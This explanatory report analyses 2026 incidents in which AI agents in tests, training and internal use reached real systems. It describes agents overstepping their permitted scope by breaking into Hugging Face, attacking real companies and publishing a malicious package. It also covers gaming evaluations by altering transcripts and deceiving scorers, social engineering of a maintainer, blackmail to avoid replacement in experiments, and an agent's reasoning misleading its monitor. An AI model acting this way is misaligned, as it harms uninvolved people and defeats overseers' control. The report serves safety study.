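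Bouke also splits the chance of escape into two factors, *e* = *a* × *b*, where *a* is the chance that the agent tries something outside its scope and *b* is the chance that the environment lets the attempt succeed. For PocketOS, *a* concerns the agent's choice to delete a volume, and *b* concerns Railway's broad tokens and missing confirmation step. Halving either factor would halve the risk at each attempt. The two aren't fully independent, since an agent may try more when earlier attempts have worked, and Bouke avoids presenting them as separate causes.

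Of the 22 incidents, twelve happened in evaluations, six in internal tests and three in training or evaluation environments that reached public services. Only one, the database deletion of July 2025, happened in deployment. Neither PocketOS nor the gym case is on the list. Bouke required a primary source from a developer, evaluator, government body or regulator, which favours events that AI developers disclose, so his counts mostly cover tests.

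Six incidents involved tasks that the agent could not complete within its scope. Nine other reports have too little detail to judge, so the true number could be as high as fifteen. The count of six is also uncertain, because a second coder who had not seen the first coder's answers agreed with them on whether a task was feasible only 55% of the time. Most of the disagreements were over whether a report had enough detail to decide.

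Thirteen of the reports state that the agent continued rather than stopping, five don't mention whether it did, and the other four are mixed. In one of those four, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 tried to abort its task but couldn't because a command was misconfigured, and it tried to give up seven more times. Someone who saw only the outcome would count that agent among those that continued.

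In 20 of the 22 cases, the environment allowed an effect outside the agent's scope. The other two were experiments designed to keep any effect inside the sandbox. This high proportion largely reflects how incidents come to be reported, since there is usually nothing to disclose when a barrier holds. It is therefore not strong evidence that loose environments are to blame. It also can't show how often environments allow such effects, because the reports don't give the number of failed attempts.

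### The ratio near 47

OpenAI's report describes an evaluation of hacking skills in which agents built an unplanned message board and later broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. No model had ever solved 198 of the evaluation's 898 tasks, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board.

Bouke adjusts for group size by dividing each group's share of the discussed tasks by the number of tasks in that group: (0.93 / 198) ÷ (0.07 / 700) ≈ 47. An unsolved task was about 47 times as likely as a solved one to come up on the board.

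This supports the idea that agents leave their scope when they can't succeed inside it, but the finding is weaker than it looks. It counts tasks rather than attempts, and agents presumably made many more attempts on tasks they could not solve, so the risk per attempt may have differed far less. It also measures discussion on an unauthorised board, not break-ins. Some of the 198 tasks that were never solved may have been possible but too hard for the agents. The calculation assumes that both of OpenAI's percentages refer to the same 898 tasks, and rounding in the 93% alone would allow anything from about 44 to 51. The finding also comes from one developer's evaluation, which is not a good basis for expecting the same ratio among coding agents in ordinary offices.

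### Misaligned goals or badly specified ones

People can agree on all these facts and still disagree about what explains them. One view is that the agents had misaligned goals, meaning goals that differ from what people wanted. The other is that the agents pursued badly specified goals too literally and had more permissions than they needed.

Axios takes the first view, presenting the gym case and the developers' test incidents as examples of the alignment problem, because an AI system trained to pursue a goal does not automatically acquire people's judgement about acceptable means. Stuart Russell made a similar point to PBS, saying that agents are getting better at pursuing the objectives they receive and that the harm grows with that ability. If this view is right, careful instructions can help only up to a point, since nobody can list every unacceptable method in advance.

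Schneier prefers the phrase "genie behavior", after the spirit in folk tales who grants a wish in a way the wisher never intended. His best evidence comes from tests by the UK AI Security Institute in which agents took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. The institute published the prompt, and in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges* Schneier concludes from it that the models broke no rules but "found loopholes in the rules". On this view, much of the remedy lies with whoever writes the instructions and grants permissions. Crane argues similarly about PocketOS, saying that instructions to a model are "advisory, not enforcing" and that the real limits belong in access tokens and in the systems that carry out deletions. Railway's own response, Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, recommends much the same remedy.

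Part of this dispute is about what "misaligned" means. The Australian Signals Directorate, a government cyber security agency, responded to the gym case with a notice that uses both explanations. ASD (2026) refers to goal misalignment and to specification gaming, in which an agent finds a shortcut that technically achieves an objective but conflicts with what the user meant. It also lists ambiguous instructions and poorly enforced boundaries as sources of risk. "Misaligned" can mean that an agent has aims of its own, or merely that it doesn't respect limits that people leave unsaid. Clearer instructions should help an agent that misses unsaid limits, but they may do little for an agent with its own aims, which could work around them.

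The gym case fits the genie reading best. Bird apparently set no rule about other people's places, and cancelling one was the surest, if perverse, way to find out whether it was possible. PocketOS fits less well because the agent had at least some relevant rules, and Replit hardly fits at all because a freeze is a clear instruction. None of the three cases gives good reason to think that the agent was pursuing anything other than its task. Most plausibly, the truth lies between the two views, and the agents gave too little weight to stated or unstated limits that kept them from finishing the job.

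Experiments can test this better than incident reports can. Bouke describes a study, *The Missing Boundary*, that varied whether an agent's constraints had degraded and whether it had the tools for an unsafe action. Agents lost control, by the study's definition, in 55% of runs when both conditions held and in fewer than 10% under any other combination. In a further set of high-risk settings, the rate fell from 62% to zero when the researchers restored the original limit, even though the dangerous tools still worked. This favours the specification view, because we would not expect agents with a settled aim of their own to change their behaviour so completely.

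*ImpossibleBench*, which Bouke also covers, gave models coding tasks whose tests contradicted the instructions, so the models could pass only by cheating. When GPT-5 could instead flag a task for a person, its cheating rate fell from 54% to 9%. Some cheating that looks determined may therefore happen because the model has no acceptable way to give up.

Other results suggest the opposite. In one study of agents with tools, a model attempted prohibited actions in 82% of runs and succeeded in 41%. In another, 23 of 25 runs included a prohibited attempt, and only three succeeded. Loose permissions can explain why some attempts did damage, but they can't fully explain why the model kept making attempts that failed. If the models were shown the prohibitions, poor specification doesn't explain it well either. Evidence of this kind is scarce because only 23 of the 102 evaluations at least partly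 distinguished blocked attempts from successful ones.

An agent's working notes can also help. Bouke quotes investigators of the Hugging Face break-in, who concluded that the agents "knew hacking Hugging Face was out of scope". An agent that crosses a limit it has recognised hasn't simply misread its instructions. This still doesn't show that it had an independent goal. Better evidence would be the agent pursuing the same unrequested goal across unrelated tasks, especially if it hid that goal.

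For PocketOS, a researcher could set up a copy of the staging task with dummy data and run the same model many times, changing one thing at a time. If an explicit ban on deleting volumes ended the deletions, the original rules were probably at fault. If a token with narrower permissions made the deletions fail but the agent kept trying, permissions had determined the damage but not the agent's behaviour. If the agent kept trying despite a clear ban and an easy way to ask for help, that would be evidence against the specification view. For the gym case, the researcher would also need to compare "is it possible to move me up?" with "move me up", because nobody outside the conversation knows which request the agent received.

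## Tests and training runs in which agents reached real systems

A company that tests its own agents wrote the prompt and usually keeps a record of every tool call, so it can compare what the agents did with what it asked them to do. Much of the detailed evidence about agents exceeding their scope therefore comes from evaluations and training runs. In a training run, a model attempts many tasks and its developer adjusts it based on how well it does.

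Many of these evaluations are capture-the-flag exercises, in which testers hide a piece of data, the flag, on a computer and the agent has to break in and retrieve it. Testers often switch off the filters that stop a released model from helping with hacking, because they want to measure the most it can do. The agent has permission to attack the target computer, and problems arise when it attacks other systems.

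In a case from April 2026, an authorised action led to an unauthorised one. According to the AI Incident Database, Anthropic told an earlier version of its model Claude Mythos Preview to get around the network restrictions of a secured sandbox and contact a researcher. The model did both, but later went beyond its instructions by posting information about its escape method on several publicly reachable websites. Anthropic said the model did not access its own weights (the numbers that make up the model) or the company's internal systems.

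### OpenAI's training runs in May 2026

The largest case so far is the break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026. It happened during an evaluation, but OpenAI traces its background to training runs two months earlier on tasks unrelated to hacking.

On 8 May, an agent had to complete a spreadsheet using files on Google Drive. OpenAI had not meant the task to be impossible, but it was, because the agent had no internet access. The agent kept looking for a way to complete it and tried to reach the internet through an internal service that supplied agents with software packages. The attempt failed but left a file in the service.

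Four days later, an agent in another training run needed a protein database file that it couldn't reach. It reasoned that some other agent might have the file and left a note in the same service: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" Other agents found notes like this the next day and added their own, and the notes gradually became a message board. OpenAI had given all the agents the same login, so they didn't need to break in to do this.

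Some of these agents also used other people's accounts. On 13 May, an agent that did have internet access used an access token that had already leaked online to search Hugging Face for the missing protein file. On 26 May, agents in unrelated research work found six more leaked tokens and used them to create a repository and a small web application on Hugging Face. OpenAI has no evidence connecting the events of 26 May to the July break-in. They still matter in deciding which case came first, because they show that agents in training were already acting on a real company's platform without permission in May. OpenAI reports no harm from this activity.

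By 26 May, agents had also used information from the message board to get internet access they weren't supposed to have. An internal team noticed the board and some of this access at around the same time.

### Warnings before the break-in

In the ExploitGym benchmark, agents are given known weaknesses in real software and try to exploit them. On 26 June, agents that OpenAI was testing on the benchmark gained administrator access to the package service. A monitoring tool raised an alert the next day. The staff who responded traced the activity to the evaluation and to the message board, and advised that the run did not need to be stopped.

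Heavy traffic from the agents brought the service down late on 4 July. This time responders found the administrator-level break-in, took the service offline and revoked the agents' credentials. OpenAI reported the flaw to JFrog, which develops the software, on 6 July. The evaluations resumed the next day on a fresh copy of the service. The leaders responsible for incident response did not yet understand that the agents had been communicating, or why it mattered.

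Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that OpenAI missed several warning signs and failed to act on them. OpenAI concedes that, in hindsight, some early signals could have prompted it to respond sooner. OpenAI closed the routes that agents had used, but the new agents got the same kind of tasks and still shared a package service. Within about a day, they had found new ways to communicate and to reach the internet.

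### How about 700 agents came to attack Hugging Face

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) gives the fullest account of the agents' behaviour. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety group. They spent six days at OpenAI's offices, and OpenAI gave them about 1,300 transcripts, which included the models' written reasoning, and the contents of the main message board.

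Starting on 7 July, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, some with budgets that let them run for days. Each agent was supposed to work alone. It was told to capture a flag by exploiting one specified weakness and warned that it would fail if it used any other approach.

The benchmark's creators estimate that 30 to 40% of the tasks are impossible because the specified weakness can't be exploited, which isn't always easy to tell in advance. Yet OpenAI counted only 198 of 898 tasks (22%) as never solved. One likely reason for the difference is that OpenAI's version of the test did not check how an agent had obtained its flag, so agents may have "solved" some impossible tasks by another route. The creators' estimate may also be too high.

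On the evening of 8 July, an agent that later called itself PHASEONE10841 concluded that its task was impossible. It had noticed other agents using the same package service, so it left a message there asking for ideas. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. About 1,200 agents eventually took part. When one found the others, it wrote in its reasoning, "OH MY GOD! There is a shared message board". Together, the agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files.

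Within hours, the agents worked out how to generate the correct flag for any task. They could have submitted these flags and passed. But they had read the paper describing ExploitGym and believed that an automated scorer would check their transcripts and reject any flag obtained in the wrong way, so they spent the next few days trying to deceive it. As far as Wijk and colleagues could tell, OpenAI had no such scorer.

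On 9 July, a second agent with the same task and a much larger budget took over from PHASEONE10841 and began assigning work to hundreds of others. While active, it sent roughly a tenth of all assignments on the board. Some agents looked for ways to replace the software they had to attack with an easier version, while others tried to alter their transcripts or interfere with the scoring. A few deliberately risked failing their own tasks in experiments that might help the rest. Agents acting as recruiters looked for others with little budget left and pressed them to volunteer.

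The agents targeted Hugging Face because they thought it might hold records of other ExploitGym runs. On 10 July, one agent found working login credentials belonging to Hugging Face users and posted them to the board. Early the next morning, it exploited a weakness in how the company processes uploaded datasets and obtained data from a production server. Hundreds of agents left their other projects to join in. By the afternoon, one agent could run its own commands on Hugging Face's servers, and agents were dividing the work among themselves under several coordinators. About 700 agents took part in total, including over 90% of the 533 that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began.

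Around 01:30 UTC on 12 July, many of the agents, including all the main coordinators, stopped at the same moment. Wijk and colleagues suspect that some outside process shut them down but don't know what it was. The remaining agents carried on until Hugging Face cut off their access on 13 July.

### What the agents reached, and who noticed

According to OpenAI, agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and gained administrator-level control over part of its infrastructure. They also downloaded four private code repositories. In another private repository, they changed code on a separate branch and opened a draft proposal to merge the changes, but the proposal was closed and the changes did not reach any product.

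Hugging Face later published a detailed timeline, and *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) reproduces its summary. According to the summary, the only customer content the agents accessed was five datasets, all apparently connected with ExploitGym or CyberGym, a similar benchmark. The agents also read some operational data about customers' searches. Hugging Face found no changes to the public models and datasets on its platform.

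The company had to rebuild the compromised machines, replace a large number of credentials and hire outside investigators. These costs make the event an incident under the OECD's definition, even though no customer is known to have lost anything.

Besides reaching Hugging Face, the agents took over a computing environment that a customer of the cloud company Modal had left open, and used it as a base for the attack. They also stored files in someone's account at a company that OpenAI calls Organization 1. Modal has confirmed that its own platform was not compromised, and OpenAI found no effect on Organization 1 beyond the use of that account.

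Hugging Face, the victim, discovered the break-in before the operator did. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, described an intrusion "driven, end to end, by an autonomous AI agent system" and said that the company did not know which model was behind it. The company's monitoring, which uses a language model to sort security alerts, had flagged the attack earlier that week. When staff tried to analyse the logs with commercial AI models, the models' safety filters blocked the requests because they contained real attack commands. The company instead used a model it could run on its own computers. It also reported the intrusion to law enforcement.

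On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to find out whether its own data had been affected. Two days later, an alert at OpenAI drew attention to agents running another internal model. These agents had found material left behind by the earlier agents and used it to regain administrator access to OpenAI's package service. From there they reached other parts of the company's research systems. While investigating on 20 July, OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them in response to the break-in, and that the name of an OpenAI server had appeared in its own investigation.

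OpenAI announced on 21 July that its models were responsible, eight days after the attack ended and five days after Hugging Face disclosed it (The Record, *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*). Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, said he strongly believed that OpenAI had no malicious intent. On 20 July, OpenAI blocked the evaluation from running, and on 25 July it stopped all training and use of the main model involved.

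### Where the three accounts differ

The accounts agree on the main events, but they describe them in different units and disagree about the motive.

| | Hugging Face's timeline, quoted by Schneier | OpenAI | Wijk and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker | "The agent", in the singular | Agents running two models, mainly an internal research model | About 700 agents, roughly 95% running the internal model and 5% GPT-5.6 Sol |
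| Dates | 9 to 13 July | Internet access from 8 July; Hugging Face compromised 11 to 13 July | Credentials found 10 July; attack from 11 July |
| Scale | About 17,600 actions | Code run on 41 servers | More than 70,000 messages and files, sent by about 1,200 agents |
| Aim | To steal the test's solutions | To solve the evaluation tasks | Mainly to learn how the scorer worked |

Most of the differences come from what each investigator could see. Hugging Face reconstructed the attack from logs recovered from the agents' base on Modal. Commands from many agents passed through that base, which probably explains why the company wrote of one attacker. The use of these logs also explains the earlier start, since the agents took over the base on 9 July and used it for other things first. The figures of 17,600 and 70,000 don't conflict, because the first counts actions in the attack and the second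 counts everything on the message board. Even on the afternoon of 11 July, only about 60% of the board's traffic concerned Hugging Face.

The disagreement about motive is larger. Hugging Face inferred that the agents wanted to copy the answers instead of solving the challenges, and the five datasets the agents took do seem to contain challenges and solutions. Wijk and colleagues think answers were a secondary aim. Many agents were already confident that their tasks had no legitimate solution, and they knew how to generate the flags. They didn't know how to make a flag look honestly obtained, and records of other runs might have revealed what the scorer checked for. At least one leading agent also hoped that Hugging Face's servers were hosting the software the agents had to attack.

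METR's account is more convincing because it draws on what the agents wrote while deciding what to do, whereas Hugging Face had evidence only of their actions. In both accounts, the agents were trying to cheat on a test. Fortune (2026) quotes Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's timeline, as saying that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and behaved somewhat cautiously.

This departure is harder to classify. The agents were explicitly told to use only the specified weakness, and they recognised that attacking Hugging Face was out of scope. Some also tried to conceal what they were doing. At least 20% of the agents whose transcripts METR had were clearly interested in altering those transcripts, and about 7% managed to make a transcript show a command other than the one they had run. The altered entries that METR found were all small trials. In the cases that Wijk and colleagues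 saw, the agents' stated reason was to fool the automated scorer, never to fool people. This concealment comes closer to scheming than anything in the Replit, PocketOS or gym cases, but the agents were still trying to pass the test they had been given.

Wijk and colleagues had no time to read most of the transcripts themselves, so they relied heavily on agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack, to analyse them. Those agents made errors that went unnoticed for some time. One summary did not make clear that an agent had acted deceptively when it used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's code under a harmless-sounding description. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report. The investigators state that nothing important to their conclusions was removed, except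 where they note it.

METR's investigation also didn't cover how the behaviour arose in training. OpenAI reports that it trained the internal model during the weeks when the first message board and the unintended internet access existed. The model could therefore plausibly have learned in training to look for other agents and for ways out of its environment, but nobody has yet published evidence to settle this.

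### Anthropic's review of 141,006 runs

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to look through its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 evaluation runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. In six of them, Claude had gained unauthorised access to real systems belonging to three organisations.

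All six runs were capture-the-flag exercises in environments provided by Irregular, an outside company that designs such tests. The prompt described the environment as a simulation without internet access, but the machines were connected because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular. The prompt also didn't limit where Claude could look for the flag.

Four of the runs involved Claude Opus 4.7 and the same victim. Irregular had given the fictional target a name that matched a real company's web domain. When Claude had difficulty reaching the fictional company, it found the real one online and attacked it. Claude took credentials and got into a database containing several hundred rows of the company's live data. Anthropic considers this the most serious effect of the three incidents. In all four runs, Claude eventually recognised that the system was real but continued.

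In the fifth run, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on PyPI, the public registry of Python software. The package was intended for a fictional company, but anyone could download it for about an hour, and 15 real systems downloaded and ran it. One belonged to a security company that routinely scans new packages for malware. Claude obtained that company's credentials and used them to go further into its systems. PyPI's security systems removed the package automatically.

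To publish the package, Mythos 5 needed a PyPI account, which required an email address. It at first thought it needed a phone number to get one, and it tried several ways of getting money to pay for a number. These all failed, but it then found an email provider that didn't ask for one. Early on, it wrote in its reasoning that publishing the package would be "NOT okay" if the internet were real, but it then convinced itself that the internet was simulated.

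In the sixth run, an internal research model couldn't reach its fictional target, so it scanned about 9,000 other targets online and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it identified the system as real and unrelated to the exercise.

Anthropic began the review on 23 July and stopped all its cyber evaluations the same day. It had identified the three incidents by 24 July, notified Irregular and the affected organisations on 27 July and published its account on 30 July. The earliest incident dated from April. None of the victims had reported anything, and the two that Anthropic reached had not noticed the intrusions. Neither the agent's operator nor the victims knew about some of these events for as long as three months. Anthropic could find them only because it had kept the transcripts.

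The total of three organisations may be too low, because it includes the security company but not the owners of the other 14 systems that ran the package. Anthropic doesn't identify those owners or describe any effect on them.

Anthropic argued in July that the incidents were closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. Its models were told to attack and at first had no reason to think anything they found was out of bounds. They also used an open connection, whereas OpenAI's agents broke through a barrier. Much of what Claude did fits this account. For example, an agent that attacks the wrong company because two companies share a name has made an error within its scope.

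Anthropic's explanation fits less well once a model had recognised that its target was real. Opus 4.7 continued after recognising this, though in two of the four runs it reasoned that the real company must be part of the exercise. Anthropic concedes that the lengths to which Mythos 5 went "fall short of ideal behavior", whatever the model believed. Because Anthropic has an interest in blaming the set-up rather than the model, an independent review would be a better basis for judging its explanation. It was discussing one with METR that would include access to all the transcripts.

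### The UK AI Security Institute's 122 runs

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is a government body that tests advanced models, often before their release. AISI's *Incident Report* describes an evaluation of seven models on two cyber ranges, simulated networks for agents to attack. No agent broke out of its sandbox. AISI had given the agents internet access so that they could download tools, and had switched off the developers' filters against hacking.

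Between 25 and 28 July 2026, agents in 10 of the 122 runs took 19 actions on the live internet that AISI had not authorised. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions across nine runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

In the most serious sequence, the agent tried to put malicious code into a real open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, invented several identities and used them to press one maintainer to accept the code. When someone questioned the proposal in public, the agent edited its earlier posts to look harmless. It also sent messages and files to real people to try to get them, or their AI coding tools, to run malicious code. The maintainer refused the proposal. A member of the public who was suspicious of the code opened it only in an isolated environment.

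One agent also left public messages offering to work with others on the same challenge, and instructions for using accounts and files it had left behind. Later agents found and used them. As at OpenAI, agents that were supposed to work separately found a way to help one another, this time on a public website.

AISI found no resulting real-world harm, although it notes that some actions had limited effects in contained circumstances. On that evidence, the event was a hazard under the OECD's definitions. AISI adds that in several cases only people's vigilance prevented the agent from succeeding.

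These agents overreached while trying to complete their task. Nobody had told them to deceive anyone, but their instructions didn't forbid social engineering or limit how they used the internet. In some runs, a mistake in the prompt led the agent to treat the challenge as unsolvable within the intended scope. The mistake can't be the whole explanation, because agents behaved the same way in other runs where they had what they needed to solve the challenge as intended.

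AISI explains that most of the 19 actions belong to one sustained line of activity by a single agent, with a handful of related actions elsewhere. The total should not be read as 19 incidents, since someone who treats a continuous episode as one incident might count one, or perhaps a few.

AISI discovered the activity on the morning of 28 July, when its security team noticed data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. It stopped all the runs within an hour. The unsanctioned actions had gone on for up to three days because AISI had no system designed to monitor the evaluation as it ran. The first came four days after OpenAI's announcement about Hugging Face and two days after Anthropic halted its own cyber evaluations. AISI acknowledges that it had judged open internet access an acceptable risk and did not revisit that judgement quickly enough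 as models improved. It told GitHub, where much of the activity took place, before publishing its account, which was public by 26 August.

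## What separates testing from deployment

For AISI, the events of late July happened in a test. The maintainer who refused the agent's code had not agreed to take part in one, and AISI later worked with GitHub to remove what the agents had left behind and to notify the users they had contacted. "Test or deployment?" sounds like one question, but it combines at least four:

1. Why did someone run the agent: to measure it, to train it or to get work done?
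2. Had the operator switched off safeguards that the public version has?
3. Did the agent's actions affect real people or systems?
4. Did the agent take the situation to be real?

The answers vary across the five settings in which people usually run agents.

| Setting | Purpose | Safeguards | Real effects | What the agent has reason to think |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated scenario built to elicit misbehaviour | See whether the model misbehaves | Depends on the test | None outside the simulation | That it is real, if the simulation is good enough |
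| Evaluation with real internet access | Measure what the model can do | Often off | Possible | Mixed signals |
| Training | Change the model | Vary | Possible if the environment has a way out | Often that it is simulated, and often correctly |
| Internal deployment | Do the developer's own work | Vary | Expected | That it is real |
| Public use | Do a customer's work | On by default, though users can relax some | Expected | That it is real |

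AI agents have gained internet access during evaluations in different ways. OpenAI's agents broke out of their test environment, AISI's had a connection by design, and Anthropic's had one by accident. Meta made the same mistake as Anthropic, and its model then exploited a weakness at another company, according to Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*. Ciaran Martin, who founded the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, told the magazine that nobody was monitoring any of these tests.

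### Scenarios built to elicit misbehaviour

Elicited behaviour appears in a scenario designed to bring it out, and Californian law exempts some of it from reporting requirements. The best-known examples of elicited behaviour come from the "agentic misalignment" experiments that Anthropic published in 2025. A model worked as an agent in a fictional company, where it could read internal emails and send messages without human approval. The emails showed that a manager planned to replace the model and was having an affair. The model could accept the replacement or threaten to expose the affair.

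Claude Opus 4 made the threat in 96% of cases, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro in 95% and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 in 80%, according to heise online's *Anthropic finds answer*. Anthropic tested 16 models. Willison quotes Anthropic's finding that models from every developer did something harmful in at least some cases, such as blackmail or leaking secrets to competitors, when that was the only way to avoid replacement or achieve their goals.

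The scenarios can fairly be called contrived, because the emails gave the model a threat, a secret and a way to use it, and left it few other ways to keep its position. Real offices seldom offer that combination, so the 96% doesn't show how often an agent would blackmail someone in ordinary work. Melanie Mitchell, a professor at the Santa Fe Institute, made a related point about the 2026 hacking tests to Scientific American: "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks." Her point applies less well to the blackmail experiments, because nobody had asked those models to blackmail anyone. Those experiments still showed that models from several developers would sometimes choose serious harm under pressure.

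Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* reports that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has had a perfect score on the same scenarios, with no blackmail. It also reports that training on prompts very similar to the test reduced blackmail without improving the model's behaviour on a separate assessment. In a 2026 follow-up, Anthropic explored other simulated workplaces and found agents that altered records, hid a code change or mislabelled a transcript.

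AISI has also simulated internal deployment, with models acting as research agents at AI companies. One part of the test measured whether models would continue sabotage. Mythos Preview did so 7% of the time, Sonnet 4.6 4% and Opus 4.6 3%. Opus 4.7 never did, but it attacked a real company in four of Anthropic's evaluation runs. The results don't conflict, because sabotaging research and attacking the wrong company are different failings. Still, the simulation would have been a poor predictor of Opus 4.7's behaviour in the evaluation. AISI advises caution about its results, partly because models increasingly recognise tests.

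### OpenAI's posting to GitHub

Some failures appear only when a developer starts using a model. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026) describes an internal model that was designed to work alone for very long periods and had already disproved a well-known mathematical conjecture. During limited internal use, OpenAI saw unwanted behaviour that its existing evaluations had not captured, and it paused access.

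In one example, an AI model working on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible, found a significant improvement. OpenAI had told it to post its results only to Slack, a workplace messaging service, but the contest's instructions ask entrants to submit results on GitHub. The model spent about an hour finding a way out of its sandbox and then posted the results publicly. Earlier models had given up on that step.

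OpenAI closed the submission quickly, but other entrants had already seen it, and six successive record-setting entries cited it. One of these came from Claude Opus 4.7, which another company was testing on the same contest. The posting therefore had a real and lasting effect, although it seems to have harmed nobody. OpenAI had restricted the model to Slack, so the posting breached an explicit prohibition, though the conflicting instructions make the breach less blatant than Replit's deletion during a freeze.

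The setting is harder to classify as testing or deployment, because OpenAI presents the case as a lesson from internal use but also says that the posting happened during "an internal evaluation". Answering the four questions separately is more informative than either label. OpenAI was measuring the model, a sandbox was in place, and the effect was real. OpenAI doesn't report what the model believed, but the contest was public, so the model had little reason to think that GitHub was staged.

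OpenAI turned these failures into new evaluations and trained the model to remember its instructions better over long runs. It also added a monitor that reviews a whole session, rather than single actions, and can pause it. After restoring limited access, OpenAI reported no serious circumvention of the safeguards over several weeks, but that statement covers only internal use of this model. The week before OpenAI published the statement, agents in one of the company's evaluations had broken into Hugging Face.

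### What the agents took to be real

In July, Anthropic attributed its own incidents largely to Claude's belief that the systems it found were part of the exercise. In a longer assessment, last updated on 10 September, Anthropic concedes that it should not have made such strong claims based only on what Claude said it believed. The assessment also adds a fourth incident, from January 2026, which the first search had missed, bringing the total to seven runs. That incident involved the early version of Opus 4.6 that repeatedly tried to abort its task.

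Most of the evidence concerns the PyPI run. Mythos 5 noted that the site's defences against bots looked like those on the real internet, but one step later it decided that the internet was probably simulated and dismissed its own objection to publishing the package. According to Anthropic's July account, the model reached this conclusion because it didn't recognise the authorities that had issued the websites' security certificates, which were genuine, and because it took the systems' 2026 date as proof of staging.

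To test how well the evidence supported this conclusion, Anthropic then showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 each tool result from the run separately. The copies classified 79% of the results as coming from real systems, but during the run the model had clearly interpreted the evidence that way in only 1% of its actions. The model could evidently recognise the signs, but something about the task or its earlier actions changed how it interpreted them.

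Anthropic paused the transcript at several points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Soon after the model had decided to publish the package, up to about 88% of its answers acknowledged that they might. This fell to about 15% by action 250, some 180 actions later, and was close to zero when the model published the package.

In one experiment, Anthropic re-ran the model from the point of decision with added signs that the internet was real. These signs raised the share of runs in which the model said its target might be real from about 11% to 88%, but it acted outside its sandbox in about 45% of runs with or without them. Only an explicit statement that the host was live on the public internet stopped it from publishing the package by its original route in every run. Even then, it looked for a simulated way to publish in 22% of runs.

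The model's tendency to continue what it was already doing seems to explain part of this. A reminder to stay within the named systems stopped the model in 90% of re-runs when it came immediately before the next action, but in only 40% when it came three turns earlier. Anthropic found no evidence that the model knew it was being dishonest. Using tools that examine the model's internal activity, it found possible signs of unspoken doubts, but it considers those results inconclusive on their own. Anthropic also relied heavily on AI models to grade the answers, and METR has not yet published the independent investigation that Anthropic agreed to.

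An agent can also correctly identify a system as real but wrongly assume that its owner has agreed to the attack, as Opus 4.7 did. When Anthropic questioned it at points during its attack on a company, it described the company as real in 89% of answers, but in 75% it claimed to have permission to access the company's system. Adding evidence that the company was real made almost no difference, and the model still acted against the company in about two-thirds of re-runs. A notice on the company's system forbidding access cut this to about 23%, mostly harmless reading, and a firm instruction from the user cut it to zero.

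Anthropic's internal research model stopped when it recognised a real company, which Anthropic found somewhat reassuring in July. That now looks more like luck, because when Anthropic re-ran the model from that point, it stopped within ten actions only 5.5% of the time. When Anthropic instead gave the model an approved way to give up, it always gave up within four turns of finding that its original target was gone.

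AISI calls its evidence on what the agents believed "a mixed picture" and can't yet say when they understood that they were acting in the real world. According to a diagram from AISI's technical report, reproduced by Willison (2026), the agent appeared to mistake the open-source project for part of its task. The diagram also summarises the agent's reasoning as it planned to delay a comment from a second account so that the comment would look independent. An agent might plan this to fool a real maintainer or a character in an exercise, so the plan doesn't show what the agent believed.

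### Whether the belief is an excuse

If the diner's agent cancelled a stranger's booking because it thought the restaurant's website was a mock-up, the mistake would excuse it only if it really thought so and had good grounds. Mythos 5 had good grounds at first, because it was told in its prompt that there was no internet access. Those grounds weakened as more real websites responded, and the model never systematically tested whether the internet was real. By the time it published the package, it had very little excuse. Opus 4.7 had even less, because it knew that the company was real and almost never questioned whether it had permission. Nobody can yet say whether AISI's agents had an excuse.

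Much of the blame belongs to the operators in any case, because they wrote the prompts and left the connections open. Forecasters need to know whether an agent that misbehaves when it thinks it is in a simulation would also misbehave when it knows the stakes are real.

There is some evidence that a model that acts harmfully in a test wouldn't do so in deployment. Anthropic built a simulated version of its capture-the-flag incidents in which the only solution was outside the permitted scope. Mythos 5 did something severely harmful, such as breaking into another party's system, in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Opus 5 and 33% for Mythos 5.1. The two newer models did so only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated.

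But Mythos 5 had been wrong on PyPI, and real systems ran its package. If an agent does harm only when it takes a situation to be staged, the chance of harm in a real situation is

*m* × *h*,

where *m* is the chance that the agent mistakes the real situation for a staged one, and *h* is the chance that it then does harm. For Opus 5, Anthropic's simulation puts *h* at 31% or more, at least under conditions designed to provoke harm. It can't measure *m* at all, because an agent in a simulation that decides it is in one has made no mistake.

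*m* may not be negligible. Anthropic notes that many of its training environments are simulated, so its models may lean towards assuming a simulation when they are unsure. In about 0.025% of Mythos 5's training episodes, the model excused reckless, dishonest or destructive behaviour on the grounds that a website or application was simulated. In one episode, it paid for a ticket with a colleague's card, reasoning that it was in a sandbox. It was right about the sandbox, but a model that learns this habit could do the same in a real office.

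An agent's belief that nothing is real can also mislead its monitors. One of Anthropic's monitoring systems, itself an AI model, flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions during the PyPI run, because the agent's reasoning had convinced the monitor that nothing was real. When Anthropic removed the reasoning and left only the actions and their results, the monitor flagged about 50%.

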